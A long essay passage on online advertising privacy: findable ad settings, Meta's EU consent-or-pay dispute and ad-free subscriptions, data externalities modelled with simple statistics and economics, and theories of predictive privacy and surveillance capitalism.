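This answers much of Solove's argument, though existing signals do less than an ideal one would. Global Privacy Control covers the sale and sharing of data, so it does little about what Instagram infers from Ruth's behaviour on Instagram. AI agents may also bring back the problem of numbers. If Ruth asks one to book a trip, it may read her calendar and give her dates to a travel company's agent, which passes her name to a hotel's agent. She probably knows only about the agent she spoke to. A browser can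 attach her preference to everything it sends, but no single program handles every step of the booking.

Many AI products do not yet offer users even one simple choice about advertising data. The researchers audited 30 products from 18 companies in October 2026 and found a documented way to opt out of the sale or sharing of data for advertising in 14 of the 29 products where the question applied. Seven of 29 let users opt out of analytics or product improvement. Companies explained what happens if the user does nothing for only 40% of all settings, and for 19% of the opt-outs that users must request from the company.

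Names can also mislead people. Anthropic keeps Claude's "incognito" chats for 30 days, and Google keeps Gemini's "temporary" chats for 72 hours. Both companies document this, but few people would guess it from the names.

The researchers read help pages and policies from inside the United States and did not test whether the controls worked. Some of the other 15 products may have an opt-out that appears only after login or only in other countries. Still, an opt-out is of little use to Ruth if specialists cannot find it in the documentation.

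### Finding the setting

Companies often point to their settings when critics complain about tracking. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote to Facebook's users in 2019 that they could find out why they were seeing an ad and change their preferences. Earlier interviews and surveys had shown that many users did not know about these controls and struggled to find them, partly because the controls were far from the feed where people spend their time.

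Im, Wang and colleagues, in *Less is Not More* (2023), tested whether moving ad settings would help people find them. They built a browser extension that altered Facebook, and 110 people used it on their own accounts to look for particular ad settings. Some versions linked to the settings from a menu on each ad, and others from a dashboard at the top of the feed. The links led either straight to specific settings or, like Facebook's own links, to general settings pages. A control group used Facebook as it was.

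The hardest task was finding which advertisers were using customer lists to reach the participant. The dashboard with direct links raised the success rate from 22.7% to 63.6%, or from 5 to 14 people in groups of about 22. Direct links improved success on every task and reduced clicks, and participants found the versions with more links just as usable as the simpler ones. So companies cannot easily defend hiding settings by saying that visible ones would overwhelm people.

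The experiment probably makes finding a setting look easier than it is. The researchers told participants that a setting existed and asked them to look for it, but most users get no such prompt. Even with the best design, more than a third failed. Some who found the setting then misunderstood what it did, which Im and colleagues blame on Facebook's confusing pages. They want regulators to make companies regularly test ad settings on users and publish the results, since companies already test the features that earn them money.

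Participants also rated Facebook's settings as more usable when the new links led to them, although the settings had not changed. This is welcome if the settings work, but if they don't, the links have only improved people's opinion of them.

### Pages that reassure

In *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?*, Farke, Balash and colleagues (2023) found that people became less worried after seeing their profile on Google's page. They asked 170 Americans to play the part of Google's ad system. Each participant saw a sample of their own searches, YouTube videos and Maps activity, some of it 18 months old, and chose the interest labels they thought Google would infer from a list of about 2,450. They then spent at least 30 seconds looking at the labels Google had really given them. The researchers asked how concerned they were about Google's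 data collection before the task, after it, and after they had seen the real labels.

Choosing labels did not significantly change people's concern, but seeing Google's labels lowered it, with a moderate effect. Only 21% of the labels participants chose were on their real lists, often because they expected more specific ones, such as a particular sports team when Google listed only "sports". Most thought Google's labels were at least somewhat accurate, and many found them too generic to worry about.

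Farke and colleagues call this the generic paradox, because vague labels can be very specific in combination. If each of ten unrelated labels applied to a fifth of the population, only about one person in ten million would have all ten. Real labels overlap a great deal, so far more people would share all ten, but the combination can still be much more specific than any single label. Participants drew a sensible conclusion from the readable labels Google showed them, but the delivery model may work from much more detailed records.

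The study had no control group, so some of the drop in concern could come from answering the same question three times. Answers held steady after the labelling task, which makes that less likely. People who refused to install an extension that could read their Google activity did not take part, so the sample probably lacks some of the most worried users. An earlier study of 153 people by the same group found a similar drop in concern after participants viewed Google's My Activity page, which lists what a person has searched for and watched.

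Feeling in control can also lead people to reveal more. In *Misplaced Confidences* (2013), Laura Brandimarte, Alessandro Acquisti and George Loewenstein describe three experiments on what they called the control paradox. In one, students filled in a profile for a campus website. Some were told that the site would publish every profile, and others that it would publish a random half. The second group disclosed less, especially in answer to intrusive questions, even though their profiles were half as likely to be published. The researchers attributed this to the random selection taking away students' feeling of control over publication. In another experiment, people given more explicit control over the release of their answers were more willing to disclose sensitive facts.

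A privacy setting could therefore leave someone worse off. Suppose Hannah tells a service ten private things, each with a 10% chance of influencing her ads, so that on average one does. If she turns on a setting that halves the chance, feels safer and tells the service thirty things instead of ten, the average rises to one and a half.

This may not happen with ad settings, since the experiments concerned publication to other people, which many users fear more than an ad. Greater openness isn't always a loss, either. If a setting works completely, Hannah can search freely about her health, which is a good reason to have it. The paradox is harmful when people's confidence grows faster than their protection.

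In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues showed people a social media feed with settings that either worked or changed the feed at random. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed did not match what they had asked for, they often held themselves responsible.

The study was about posts rather than ads, but ad settings are just as hard to check. Someone who presses "See less" and still sees a nappy ad cannot tell whether the control failed, whether she would have seen three such ads without it, or whether she did something wrong. A company that measures its settings by user satisfaction could therefore conclude that a useless setting is a success. An outside audit of the ads, like Castleman and Korolova's, can show whether a setting works.

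### What people object to in the guesses

A dashboard of generic labels doesn't show what a company could infer. Language models can make much more personal guesses, and in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed some to 18 regular ChatGPT users. Their tool extracted facts from each person's exported chats and drew further conclusions from those facts, giving each conclusion a confidence score and linking it to the messages behind it. In the paper's illustrative example, a woman asks for help with a sick-leave note, mentions a recurring fever and offers to send some work that night. The tool infers, with 78% confidence, that she may feel under pressure to work while ill.

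Participants judged 215 inferences about themselves and were more curious than distressed. Most still found at least one that made them uncomfortable, because it was wrong or distorted, or because it was accurate but they wanted it kept private or saw no need for the system to have it. Some wanted to correct or remove misleading inferences, while others accepted that an accurate inference existed but wanted to limit who could use it. Participants were generally comfortable with the chatbot's provider making and using inferences, including those who described themselves as very concerned about privacy. They were markedly less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using them.

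Nissenbaum's theory would predict this, since the same information can be acceptable in one context and not in another. It also makes ad settings harder to design. An advertiser on ChatGPT never sees the inference, but its ad can reach a person because of it. A user who trusts the provider but distrusts advertisers would need to know which of these facts matters to her before choosing a setting, and the phrase "we don't share your chats with advertisers" addresses only the first.

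The study had only eighteen participants, all willing to hand over their chat histories, so it cannot show how common these views are. The inferences came from the researchers' tool, so they indicate what a language model could conclude, not what OpenAI stores. The study is more useful for the range of objections participants raised. A single off switch would satisfy people who want no advertiser to benefit, but someone who only wants a mistake corrected needs a way to edit the profile.

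### Meta's choices in Europe

A person can find a control and fully understand it but still be unable to accept the consequences of using it. The longest-running test of whether users can refuse freely is Meta's dispute with the EU, during which the company has changed its offer to users several times.

The dispute concerns the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that places extra duties on the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Since March 2024, a gatekeeper has needed people's consent to combine their data across its services for advertising, or to use data about them from other companies' sites. If people refuse, it must offer them an equivalent but less personalised service. It also may not design its screens to steer people's choice.

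| From | What Meta offered adults in the EU | Monthly fee for no ads |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Free use with personalised ads, or a subscription without ads | €9.99 on the web, €12.99 on a phone |
| November 2024 | The same choice, then a free option with "less personalised" ads for people who chose ads | €5.99 on the web, €7.99 on a phone |
| January 2026 | The same options, but people who choose ads must answer a question about which kind | Unchanged |

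Regulators call the original version "consent or pay". Meta introduced it after the EU's top court ruled that the company must get consent before showing people ads tailored to their data (Fortune, 2024). The judges had written that people who refuse should have an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee", which Meta took as support for a subscription.

In April 2025, the Commission decided that the model broke the Digital Markets Act and fined Meta €200 million. The decision covers only March to November 2024, before the free alternative arrived, according to SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act*. *How will the EU DMA "pay or consent" decision impact Meta's business?*, a hostile analysis of the published text, sets out the reasoning. The law lets the less personalised service be worse if the loss of quality follows directly from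 not using the data, but the Commission considers a fee a condition of access, not a loss of quality. So if Meta lets anyone use Facebook free, it cannot charge people for the version that does not combine their data.

Meta has appealed. In its compliance report, Meta (2026) argues that data protection authorities and the EU's top court have endorsed subscriptions in principle as a way to obtain valid consent. It says that the free option with less personalised ads goes well beyond what the law requires, and describes that option as a "dimmer switch" that lets people turn down the relevance of their ads.

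Meta made small changes in June 2025, and the European Commission announced in July that they were not enough. In December, the Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) welcomed new screens as an "effective choice" between sharing all their data and sharing less. A spokesperson said the case remained open, according to The Current's *Meta will offer EU users option of less personalized ads*.

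Those screens began to appear in January 2026, and Meta planned to make them impossible to dismiss from March. They first ask the user to subscribe or to "use free of charge with ads". If she chooses ads, she must agree to Meta's use of her data for advertising before Meta asks whether she wants personalised or less personalised ads.

### Are the new screens fair?

BEUC, which represents more than 40 European consumer groups, argues in *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026) that Meta's screens still break the law. It accepts that Meta has removed one very misleading step. In the 2024 version, people who chose ads saw a message saying they were "all set" before they reached the choice between kinds of ads. BEUC thinks most of them probably stopped there and stayed on personalised ads, which was the default.

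BEUC's main complaint now is the order of the questions. The opening screen offers ads or a subscription, much like the choice the Commission had found unlawful. Someone who dislikes tracking but doesn't mind ads may pay €5.99 a month without learning that a free option would have given her much of what she wanted. BEUC wants all the options presented at the same level.

BEUC also objects that Meta carries over the answer from the previous screens, so the personalised option is likely to be already selected. People who never reached the question in 2024 now find it answered for them. Meta replies that nobody can get past this screen without choosing and that anyone can change the choice later. A compulsory question is clearly better than one that people never see, but if an answer is already selected, the quickest way to continue is to accept it. Even the hostile analysis of the Commission's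 decision says that Meta could easily fix the preselection.

The wording also favours personalised ads. Meta warns that less personalised ads will be "less related to your interests", that ad breaks may pause browsing, and that the user's ability to advertise and earn money will be limited. These warnings are true and relevant, and Meta should include them. The problem is that, according to BEUC, Meta describes only the benefits of personalised ads and omits the tracking behind them.

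BEUC is a campaigning organisation, and its evidence comes from a close reading of the screens. It did not measure how many people misunderstood them, and it often qualifies its claims with "likely". Meta has not proved that people understand the screens either, and BEUC says the company has offered no evidence that it tested them on users for neutrality.

The Commission promised to ask Meta and others about the uptake and effects of the new model. Neither Meta nor the Commission appears to have published the share of people who chose each option, and the Commission does not appear to have issued a further decision on the screens. The shares alone would show little about why people chose as they did, since someone may leave ads personalised because they like them, as Tom does, or because they are in a hurry. A better test would be to show random groups the same options in different orders,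 with and without a preselected answer. If the results barely changed, Meta could fairly say that people were expressing a preference, but large changes would mean that the design of the screens was strongly influencing what people chose.

### What a subscriber gets

People who pay may also misunderstand what they are buying. In *Does Ad-Free Mean Less Data Collection?*, by Mousavi, Zannettou and colleagues (2026), two of the researchers opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook and X. They used the European right to a copy of one's own data to download theirs before, during and after a month on the ad-free plan. They then sorted 365 files by whether the data served only advertising, only other purposes, or both.

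| | Files used only for advertising | Removed on the ad-free plan |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 7 | 4 |
| Facebook | 12 | 5 |
| X | 6 | 0 |

Instagram removed the lists of ads the researchers had seen or clicked, and Facebook removed the lists of their ad interests and the advertisers they had interacted with. Both kept a file of categories that advertisers can use to reach a person, but added nothing to it. X continued to record events in other companies' mobile apps, such as installs and logins, so that it could later credit them to an ad. No platform removed any of the files that serve both advertising and other purposes, which are a much larger group.

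This result comes from two people's accounts and depends on how the researchers sorted the files, and no outsider can check that a download is complete. The result does not show that Meta broke a promise. Meta says it will not combine subscribers' data for personalised ads, but it has not said it will collect much less data. A feed that recommends posts still needs a record of what people watch.

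But many people think platforms should do more than that. Of 255 people surveyed in the EU, including legal and technology professionals, 69% thought a platform should collect less data from those who pay to avoid ads, but only 17% thought it would. About a third (34%) said unchanged data collection would affect their decision to choose an ad-free plan. The professionals answered much as the general public did and were no more trusting. Most respondents seem to have understood the arrangement quite well and disliked it.

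### When a price makes refusal unfree

There is a good case that a subscription is a fair alternative. Running a social network costs money, and users can contribute by paying or by seeing profitable ads. Nobody has a right to a free social network, any more than to a free newspaper. If people can refuse personalised ads without paying and still get everything, those who accept the ads subsidise those who don't. Meta says it has lowered its price after talks with regulators, and that subscribers get the same service as everyone else apart from the ads. People can still refuse freely when refusing costs a modest fee of a few euros a month.

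Critics of this argument often appeal to rights. Wolters Kluwer's *The DMA's Teeth*, a post on a competition-law blog, objects that Meta's model barters a fundamental right for money. That objection is not quite enough, because people often spend money to protect their privacy, for example on curtains. The difference here is that the same company does the profiling and sells relief from it, so it can set the price of refusal and has a reason to set it high.

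The price also has to fit what the person is refusing. Hannah may not mind ads for cars or coffee, but she doesn't want Meta to use her pregnancy to target them. In 2023, Meta would sell her only a service with no ads at all, which is a larger and more expensive product than she wants. The free option that followed at least separates refusing this use of her data from refusing all ads.

Meta charges for each account, so a person who uses both Facebook and Instagram on a phone pays €7.99 plus €5, or €12.99 a month. That is about 0.4% of a monthly income of €3,000 and more than 2% of an income of €600. Solove's problem of numbers also applies to fees. If twenty services each charged €5.99, refusing them all would cost about €120 a month, so a fee that is reasonable for one company may be unaffordable if many companies charge it.

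Whether people can freely refuse also depends heavily on how easily they can leave, and leaving a social network is far harder than leaving a newspaper. The same €5.99 is therefore a fair offer from a newspaper but closer to a compulsory charge from a social network, which is a good reason for the EU to have a stricter rule for gatekeepers. In September 2025, Meta announced that users in Britain would have only the original two choices, paying or accepting full tracking.

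A worse service can also discourage people from refusing. ChatGPT's ad-free option has lower message limits, and Meta's less personalised option has ad breaks that people cannot skip. BEUC argues that the breaks are unlawful because having less data does not force Meta to show them. The hostile analysis of the Commission's decision suggests that they might count as a permitted loss of quality. BEUC's reading fits the law's wording better, since Meta chose the breaks as a way to recover money and they do not follow directly from having less data.

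The severity of the breaks matters more for agency. Breaks that last a few seconds and come only now and then leave Hannah with her friends, her messages and a real choice. If they were long and frequent enough to wear people down until they agreed to personalised ads, they would be a penalty for refusing. Meta must know how many people switch back and how soon after a break, so the Commission could find out which is happening.

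Even without the breaks, the free option lets people refuse only part of the profiling. Meta still uses their age, gender, location and device, the ads they respond to and the content they are viewing. If Hannah opens a post about miscarriage, Meta can still use that post to help choose an ad. The law may not help her much here, because the duty in dispute concerns combining data across services. According to the analysis, Meta might avoid that duty by running separate ad systems for Facebook and Instagram, each with its own profile of her. For now, Meta offers only the subscription to adults who want no ads based on any of this data.

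## Inferences drawn from other people's data

Suppose Hannah pays for Meta's subscription, clears her history and turns off personalised ads everywhere else. Millions of other women have done none of this, and companies have records of what some of them read and bought while pregnant. A company that still has a few ordinary facts about Hannah, such as her age and town, can compare her with those women and guess other things about her, such as whether she is pregnant. Economists call this a data externality, meaning the effect of one person's data on what a company can infer about someone else.

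Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, call the result the "tyranny of the minority", because the few who disclose something make the choice for everybody else. Their main example is the American retailer Target, which wanted to know which of its customers were pregnant. Some had disclosed this by signing up for its baby shower registry. Analysts identified the shopping habits that distinguished these women, then searched for the same habits in other customers' records. The women on the registry must have been a tiny share of Target's customers, but the rule the analysts learned from them worked on the rest.

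Target could infer that a customer was pregnant even if she had not joined its baby registry. Its analysts compared her purchases with those of women who had joined, so the inference needed both her data and theirs. Lookalike audiences rely on the same kind of comparison. *Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2023) gives a larger example. If only a small percentage of Facebook's more than two billion users state their sexual orientation, those several million people are still enough to train a model that guesses everyone else's from what they Like.

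Barocas and Nissenbaum argue that one person's refusal loses its value only to the extent that the people who consent resemble the whole population. But women who join a shop's registry may have more money than those who don't, and people who refuse tracking may differ from those who accept it in the very ways a company wants to predict. The company's guesses about refusers will then be worse, but it may still act on them.

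### How much a refusal protects

Suppose a service wants to estimate how strongly Hannah will respond to ads for baby goods, on a scale where the average person scores zero. Her score is the sum of two components, one that she shares with her group (say, women of her age in her town) and one that is hers alone. Each has a variance of 1, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean, a standard measure of uncertainty. A service that has seen nobody's data therefore has an uncertainty of 2 about her score.

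Hannah refuses, but the service sees the scores of n other women in the group. One woman's score gives little information about the shared component because it also includes her individual component. Over many women, the individual components tend to cancel out. Precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, adds up across independent pieces of evidence. The precision about the shared component starts at 1 and each woman's score adds 1, so after n women it is n + 1 and the remaining variance is 1/(n + 1). Hannah's own component keeps its variance of 1 because the other women's scores give no information about it, so the total remaining variance for Hannah is 1 + 1/(n + 1).

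| Other women who share | Uncertainty left about Hannah | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% |
| 9 | 1.1 | 45% |
| 99 | 1.01 | 49.5% |
| Very many | 1 | 50% |

If the nine women in the third row average a score of 2, the best guess for Hannah is nine-tenths of that, or 1.8. But her own component may be far below zero because her pregnancy has ended, and no amount of data about other women would show that.

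Refusing protects only the individual component, but it protects Hannah more than the table may suggest. The typical size of the service's error is the square root of the variance, so it falls by only 29%, from 1.41 to 1, when everybody else shares. If Hannah shared her score too, the error would fall to zero.

The 50% limit also depends on the two components having equal variance. If the shared component had a variance of 9 and the individual one a variance of 1, other people's data could remove up to 90% of the uncertainty. If the variances were reversed, it could remove at most 10%. Needs that come with age are probably closer to the first case, and a preference for a particular make of bicycle is probably closer to the second.

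The service must also be able to place Hannah in the group. If it did not have her age or her town, the other women's scores would not help and the uncertainty would stay at 2. Existing settings rarely withhold such details, since even Meta's less personalised ads use age, gender and location.

### Why shared data is cheap

People often say they value their privacy and then give up their data for very little. One explanation is that they don't mean it. Another, which economists have proposed, is that other people have already given away much of the information each person would be selling.

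*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a platform that buys data from users whose traits are correlated. For each unit of uncertainty the platform removes about a user, it gains 1 and she loses an amount v, whether the data came from her or from someone else. The platform makes each user a take-it-or-leave-it offer of money or services, which she accepts if it covers the extra privacy she loses by sharing. The platform doesn't have to compensate her for what other people's data reveals about her, because she would lose that privacy even if she refused.

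Their price formula can be written in terms of r, the uncertainty that remains about a person after everyone else has shared. Her data is a noisy record of her trait, with a noise variance of 1, so sharing it reduces that uncertainty by r²/(r + 1), and the price is v times this reduction. In Hannah's case, r is 2 if nobody else shares, which gives a price of 4v/3. If very many others share, r is 1 and the price levels off at v/2, less than half as much. The price approaches zero only when other people reveal almost everything about her. If r were 0.1, it would be less than a hundredth of v.

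Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate that extreme with two people whose traits are almost identical. The platform can learn one unit of information about each person. The first person values keeping that unit private at 0.5, and the second at 10. The platform can easily buy the first person's data, which also reveals the second person. The second person then has almost nothing left to protect and sells for almost nothing. Because that sale also reveals the first person, the first person cannot charge much either. The platform gains 2 and the two users lose 10.5 in privacy, even though nobody made a bad decision.

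The market works well in this model if the people who care most about privacy have traits unrelated to anyone else's. Otherwise, users usually share too much data, and society can end up worse off than with no trade in data at all. In one example with two communities of ten people, fairly small correlations between the communities are enough for this to happen. A rival platform does not reliably help, and may even make things worse, because users who want to avoid exposure spread across two networks and lose some of the benefit of being on the same one.

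The model does not show that real data markets do harm, because that depends on v, which the economists assume rather than measure. For Tom, who likes his bicycle ads, v may be close to zero. But the model shows that a low price is poor evidence of a low v. Companies therefore cannot prove that people don't care about privacy by pointing to the low prices they accept for their data, though some of those people may not care.

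In *The Economics of Social Data*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020) derive the harm from data sharing rather than assume it. In their model, a data company buys information from consumers and sells it to a firm, which uses it to set prices. The amount each consumer will pay for the product has a part shared with other consumers and an individual part. Sharing data can cost consumers money, because the firm charges more when it learns that they will pay more. But it can also help them learn from other people's experience how much they are likely to enjoy the product.

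The data company pays each consumer in proportion to what her data adds to the firm's knowledge. If it sells only anonymous data, the firm learns about the market as a whole, and each extra person adds less and less. If consumers know exactly what they would pay, and a common component accounts for half the variation in those amounts, a thousand consumers together receive exactly as much as one would alone, so each gets a thousandth of that amount. The data company's income from the firm still grows with the number of consumers.

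The result changes if the data identifies people. Each person's payment then stays above zero however many others share their data, because other people's data doesn't reveal what is particular to her. With the same numbers, her payment falls to half of what she would get alone and no further. An ad system that predicts each person's response is closer to this case than to anonymous market data, so the finding that payments vanish in large markets applies more to statistics on crowds than to profiles of individuals.

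Bergemann and colleagues also describe cases where the externality benefits people. If a health scare distorts everyone's view of a treatment in the same way, each person can correct her own view by comparing it with many others. People would gain from sharing their data, but the data company could not profit from arranging it, so people would share too little.

Their model assumes a monopoly data company that pays cash for data and sells it for use in setting prices, although they argue that any use of data against consumers would have similar effects. They conclude that rights of control over one's own data are "insufficient" for the efficient use of information. That conclusion concerns total gains and losses, so a right may still protect the person who uses it even if it does not fix the market. In Hannah's case, it protects half of what there was to know.

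### Predictive privacy and relational accounts

Philosophers and lawyers have drawn stronger conclusions. In an earlier article, also called *Predictive privacy*, Mühlhoff (2021) proposes a kind of privacy that a company can violate without obtaining any of a person's secrets. This happens when someone uses many other people's data to predict sensitive information about a person, against her will or without her knowledge, and the prediction leads to decisions that affect anyone's well-being or freedom. The prediction need not be correct. If an insurer charges Hannah more because it wrongly predicts that she is pregnant, it has still violated her privacy.

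Mühlhoff's main ethical worry is what he calls the prediction gap. A model trained on data from thousands of people yields a probability, such as a 70% chance that a woman with certain purchases is pregnant. To act on it, a company has to treat a particular woman as pregnant without knowing whether she is. Mühlhoff thinks that reducing a person to the most likely category in this way violates human dignity.

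Mühlhoff's argument fits a rejected loan application better than it fits an ad. The auction for Hannah's attention doesn't require a decision about whether she is pregnant, because it uses the predicted 0.7% chance that she will respond without rounding it to yes or no. Mühlhoff could reply that the outcome is still all or nothing, since Hannah sees either the cot or something else. But a tentative estimate that loses most auctions categorises her much more weakly than a refusal of credit would.

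Mühlhoff's 2023 article widens the definition to cover predictions that *could* result in unequal treatment, and treats predictive privacy as belonging to the community as well as to individuals. On this view, the danger is that a few companies can make predictions about almost anyone, whether or not they have yet used this power against a given person. Pettit reasons similarly about the slave with the kindly owner.

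The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen is more concerned with the relations that data creates among people. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, explains the idea with a person who uploads a photo of a new dog to Instagram. The upload creates a "vertical" relation between that person and the company, and "horizontal" relations between that person and everyone who shares relevant traits with them. Viljoen writes in the LPE Project's *Data Governance for a Society of Equals* that even if a woman gives Google perfect consent, or receives a wage for her data, Google can still use what it learns to profile other women, other cat lovers and other people who let their phone batteries die.

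Viljoen argues in *Socializing Data Value* (2021) that proposals to give people control over their data and proposals to pay them for it share a flaw, since both deal only with the relation between one person and one company. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), she argues that data collection is wrong when it produces or worsens social inequality or damages a person's ability to form her own self. Her remedy is democratic control over what data people produce and for what purposes. Some uses would be acceptable on this view, such as a public clinic predicting which patients will miss a check-up and telephoning them, even though the clinic relies on horizontal relations as much as Target did.

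### Whom a guess wrongs

A pharmacist who puts sun cream by the door in June is using other people's purchases to predict what new customers will want, and nobody has grounds for complaint. Hannah has no obvious right to stop other women from talking about their pregnancies, or to stop a company from learning something general from women who chose to tell it. If it were wrong in itself to make predictions about people from their group membership, doctors would wrong older patients by asking about chest pain because of their age.

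Mühlhoff accepts part of this. He counts the link between smoking and cancer as useful knowledge drawn from many people's data, and the 2021 article leaves open whether an inference that nobody acts on wrongs anyone. But he also holds that it is generally wrong to treat people on the basis of predictions, even reasonable ones. That is too strong, because it implies that the doctor acts wrongly. The cot ad hurts Hannah because of its subject and timing. It would hurt her just as much if the company had worked everything out from her own searches.

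So drawing a guess from other people's data seems to add little to the wrong. It matters more for the remedy, because Hannah could have prevented the guess drawn from her searches by withholding them, but not the guess drawn from other people's data.

Some complaints about classification concern unfairness rather than privacy. If a system shows better-paid jobs mainly to men because men have clicked on them more often, women can fairly object even though the company has learned nothing private about them. The title of Dwork and Mulligan (2013), *It's Not Privacy, It's Not Fair*, makes the same distinction. Privacy controls do little to prevent this kind of unfairness, since a woman who refuses profiling still does not see the job.

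Suppose next that the company can make the guess but never uses it on Hannah. She sees no adverts for cots, pays no higher prices and gets no awkward looks from colleagues. Her loss then seems small, and on Mühlhoff's original definition there is no violation. The wider definition of 2023 would still count one if the company could act on the guess later. It is reasonable to fear later use, because the company might sell its model to a lender, but a setting that meets the security condition would prevent this without the drastic step of stopping millions of other women from sharing their data.

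### Deciding together

Mühlhoff thinks that ordinary users, whom he calls data donors, have a duty to make sure the data they submit does not help companies mistreat others. It is hard to see how one person could carry out this duty alone. If a thousand women in Hannah's group share their scores and one of them stops, the remaining uncertainty about Hannah rises by about a millionth, from 1.000999 to 1.001. The woman who stops gives up whatever she gained from sharing and does Hannah practically no good. Only a large number of people acting together could make a difference, so most of the proposals are for collective decisions.

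Bergemann and colleagues mention consumer unions that would bargain with platforms on behalf of their members, taking account of what the members' data reveals about one another. Mühlhoff (2023) goes further and would let consent justify data processing only when the consequences fall on the person who consents, so consent could not justify training predictive models. Public debate would decide which uses of data, even anonymous data, are lawful. His examples of uses that might qualify are health research, spam filtering and content moderation, and advertising is not among them. Supervisory authorities might have to approve new models in advance, and affected groups could demand information about existing models or have them corrected or deleted.

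Under rules like these, Tom could lose the ads he likes even if he understands the system and wants it to continue, because his data also concerns other people. But so does nearly everything people do in company. Someone who mentions in an interview that she had postnatal depression makes it slightly easier to guess things about other mothers, yet few would want a committee to decide whether she may mention it. Uma Narayan's worry about states overriding people's choices applies to committees as well.

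Majorities can also choose badly for minorities. If 60% of users voted to keep pregnancy predictions because they like the discounts, Hannah would be worse off than with a personal switch. Mühlhoff concedes in a note that a data cooperative run by its members could train models that others then use to discriminate against minorities. It is also unclear who would vote, because an ad delivery model may treat people alike based on an unnamed mixture of habits, without those people knowing that they form a group.

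Barocas and Nissenbaum recommend a less sweeping precedent from medicine. Before researchers ask a patient to join a trial, an ethics board judges whether the trial is worth its risks. The board can forbid a trial that patients would have agreed to, but it cannot force anyone to take part, so the patient's consent still matters without being the only protection. A similar arrangement could suit advertising. A public body could forbid anyone to build a model that detects miscarriages for advertisers, and Tom could still decide for himself about bicycles. Barocas and Nissenbaum accept that consent has a role, and argue only that privacy protection should never have depended on it alone.

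### Settings on data and settings on use

A company makes an inference when it calculates that Hannah may have been pregnant, and acts on it when the inference affects what she sees. A setting that lets Hannah withhold her data can only make the inference less accurate, but a rule against acting on it can work however accurate it is.

Suppose a cot maker bids $20 per sale and the best rival ad is worth 6 cents per showing. From Hannah's searches and her group's behaviour, the system estimates a 0.9% chance that she will buy the cot. From the group's behaviour alone, it estimates 0.5%. The average for all users is 0.1%.

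| What Hannah has done | Rate that enters the auction | Value of the cot ad | Beats the rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9% | 18 cents | Yes |
| Deleted all her own data except her age and town | 0.5% | 10 cents | Yes |
| Barred the system from using any prediction about her | 0.1% | 2 cents | No |

In the last row, the company could still calculate the 0.5% figure, which could become more precise as more women joined the group, but Hannah's ads would not change. The average that replaces that figure also comes from other people's data, but it is the same for everyone, so the system does not single her out.

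Near the end of their article, Acemoglu and colleagues suggest a setting very like this one, which would let users decide whether companies may use other people's data in the ads shown to them. They think this might remove some or all of the harm, but leave open whether companies could easily build it and whether users would trust it. In their main, more ambitious proposal, a third party would collect everyone's data, remove whatever correlates with the data of people who refuse to share theirs with the platform, and pass on the rest. In the model, the platform then learns nothing about the people who refuse and as much as before about everyone else. But the third party needs Hannah's data to work out what to remove, so she would have to give it the information she wants to keep private. The economists acknowledge that the scheme works only if everyone can trust the third party completely.

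A rule on use is also easier for outsiders to check. Nobody outside Meta can tell whether its model could guess that Hannah was pregnant. But researchers can create accounts that differ only in age and sex, turn the setting on, and see whether the ads still differ, much as others have compared the ads TikTok showed to minors and adults.

A switch that stops a company from using "your activity" would not change the second row of the table, because the 0.5% does not come from Hannah's activity. The rule must cover predictions about her from any source, including her age, sex and town. Even that rule would not cover contextual ads, because the system can learn from earlier readers which ads work beside an article about miscarriage. To block those, Hannah would also need a filter that keeps the topic out of her auctions.

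An advertising setting doesn't restrict an insurer or lender that buys the same prediction, so legal limits on use would have to cover them. The setting doesn't protect other people either. When Ruth looked at prams for her sister, her visits added a little to what Meta's model can predict about 34-year-old women. To avoid that, she would have to keep her visits out of the model's training data altogether.

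## The surveillance capitalism argument against user settings

A rule that barred the system from using any prediction about Hannah would stop the cot ads, but Meta would have to write the rule, build it and keep it working as its models changed. A setting meets the condition of security only if the company cannot withdraw it or make it ineffective at will. Shoshana Zuboff thinks nobody should expect a company that makes its money by selling predictions to restrain itself in this way. Her theory includes a simpler argument about incentives, which a reader can accept while rejecting the rest.

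### Surplus and prediction

Zuboff's *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* begins with Google's early years. The company recorded what people searched for and clicked on, and learned to use this data to improve its search engine. After the dotcom crash, with investors pressing for revenue, it began using the same data to predict which ads people would click. Its revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

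Behavioural surplus is Zuboff's term for behavioural data beyond what a company needs to provide or improve its service. When Ruth searches for prams, Google needs her words to answer the query, and a record of the result she clicked helps it rank results for other people. If Google uses that record a month later to show her an ad for a car seat, the record becomes surplus. Zuboff's *Caveat Usor* adds that the surplus includes signals people don't know they are giving, such as their use of exclamation marks or the colours in their photographs.

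The company turns the surplus into prediction products, which are calculations of what people will do now, soon or later, and sells them to other businesses. In the pram auction, the prediction product is the 0.7% chance that Ruth will buy. Advertisers are the customers, and on Zuboff's account users supply only the raw material and are not themselves the product.

Competition then drives sellers of predictions to collect more data. Larger and more varied data both improve predictions, so companies extended collection from web pages to cars, living rooms and tones of voice. Eventually, Zuboff argues, companies discover that the surest way to predict what people will do is to influence it, a stage she calls "economies of action". Her examples include the game Pokémon Go, which steered players towards restaurants and shops that had paid for visitors, and an insurer that can shut down a car's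 engine when a payment is late.

The evidence that companies collect personal data is much stronger than the evidence that they can use it to influence people. One of Zuboff's main examples is Facebook's emotional contagion experiment, published in 2014, which altered the mood of people's feeds without telling them. It changed the share of emotional words in their own posts by about a tenth of a percentage point at most. The persuasion experiments with language models also found that having a profile of the person adds little. An insurer that can switch off a car's engine has real power over the driver, but that power has more to do with credit than with prediction.

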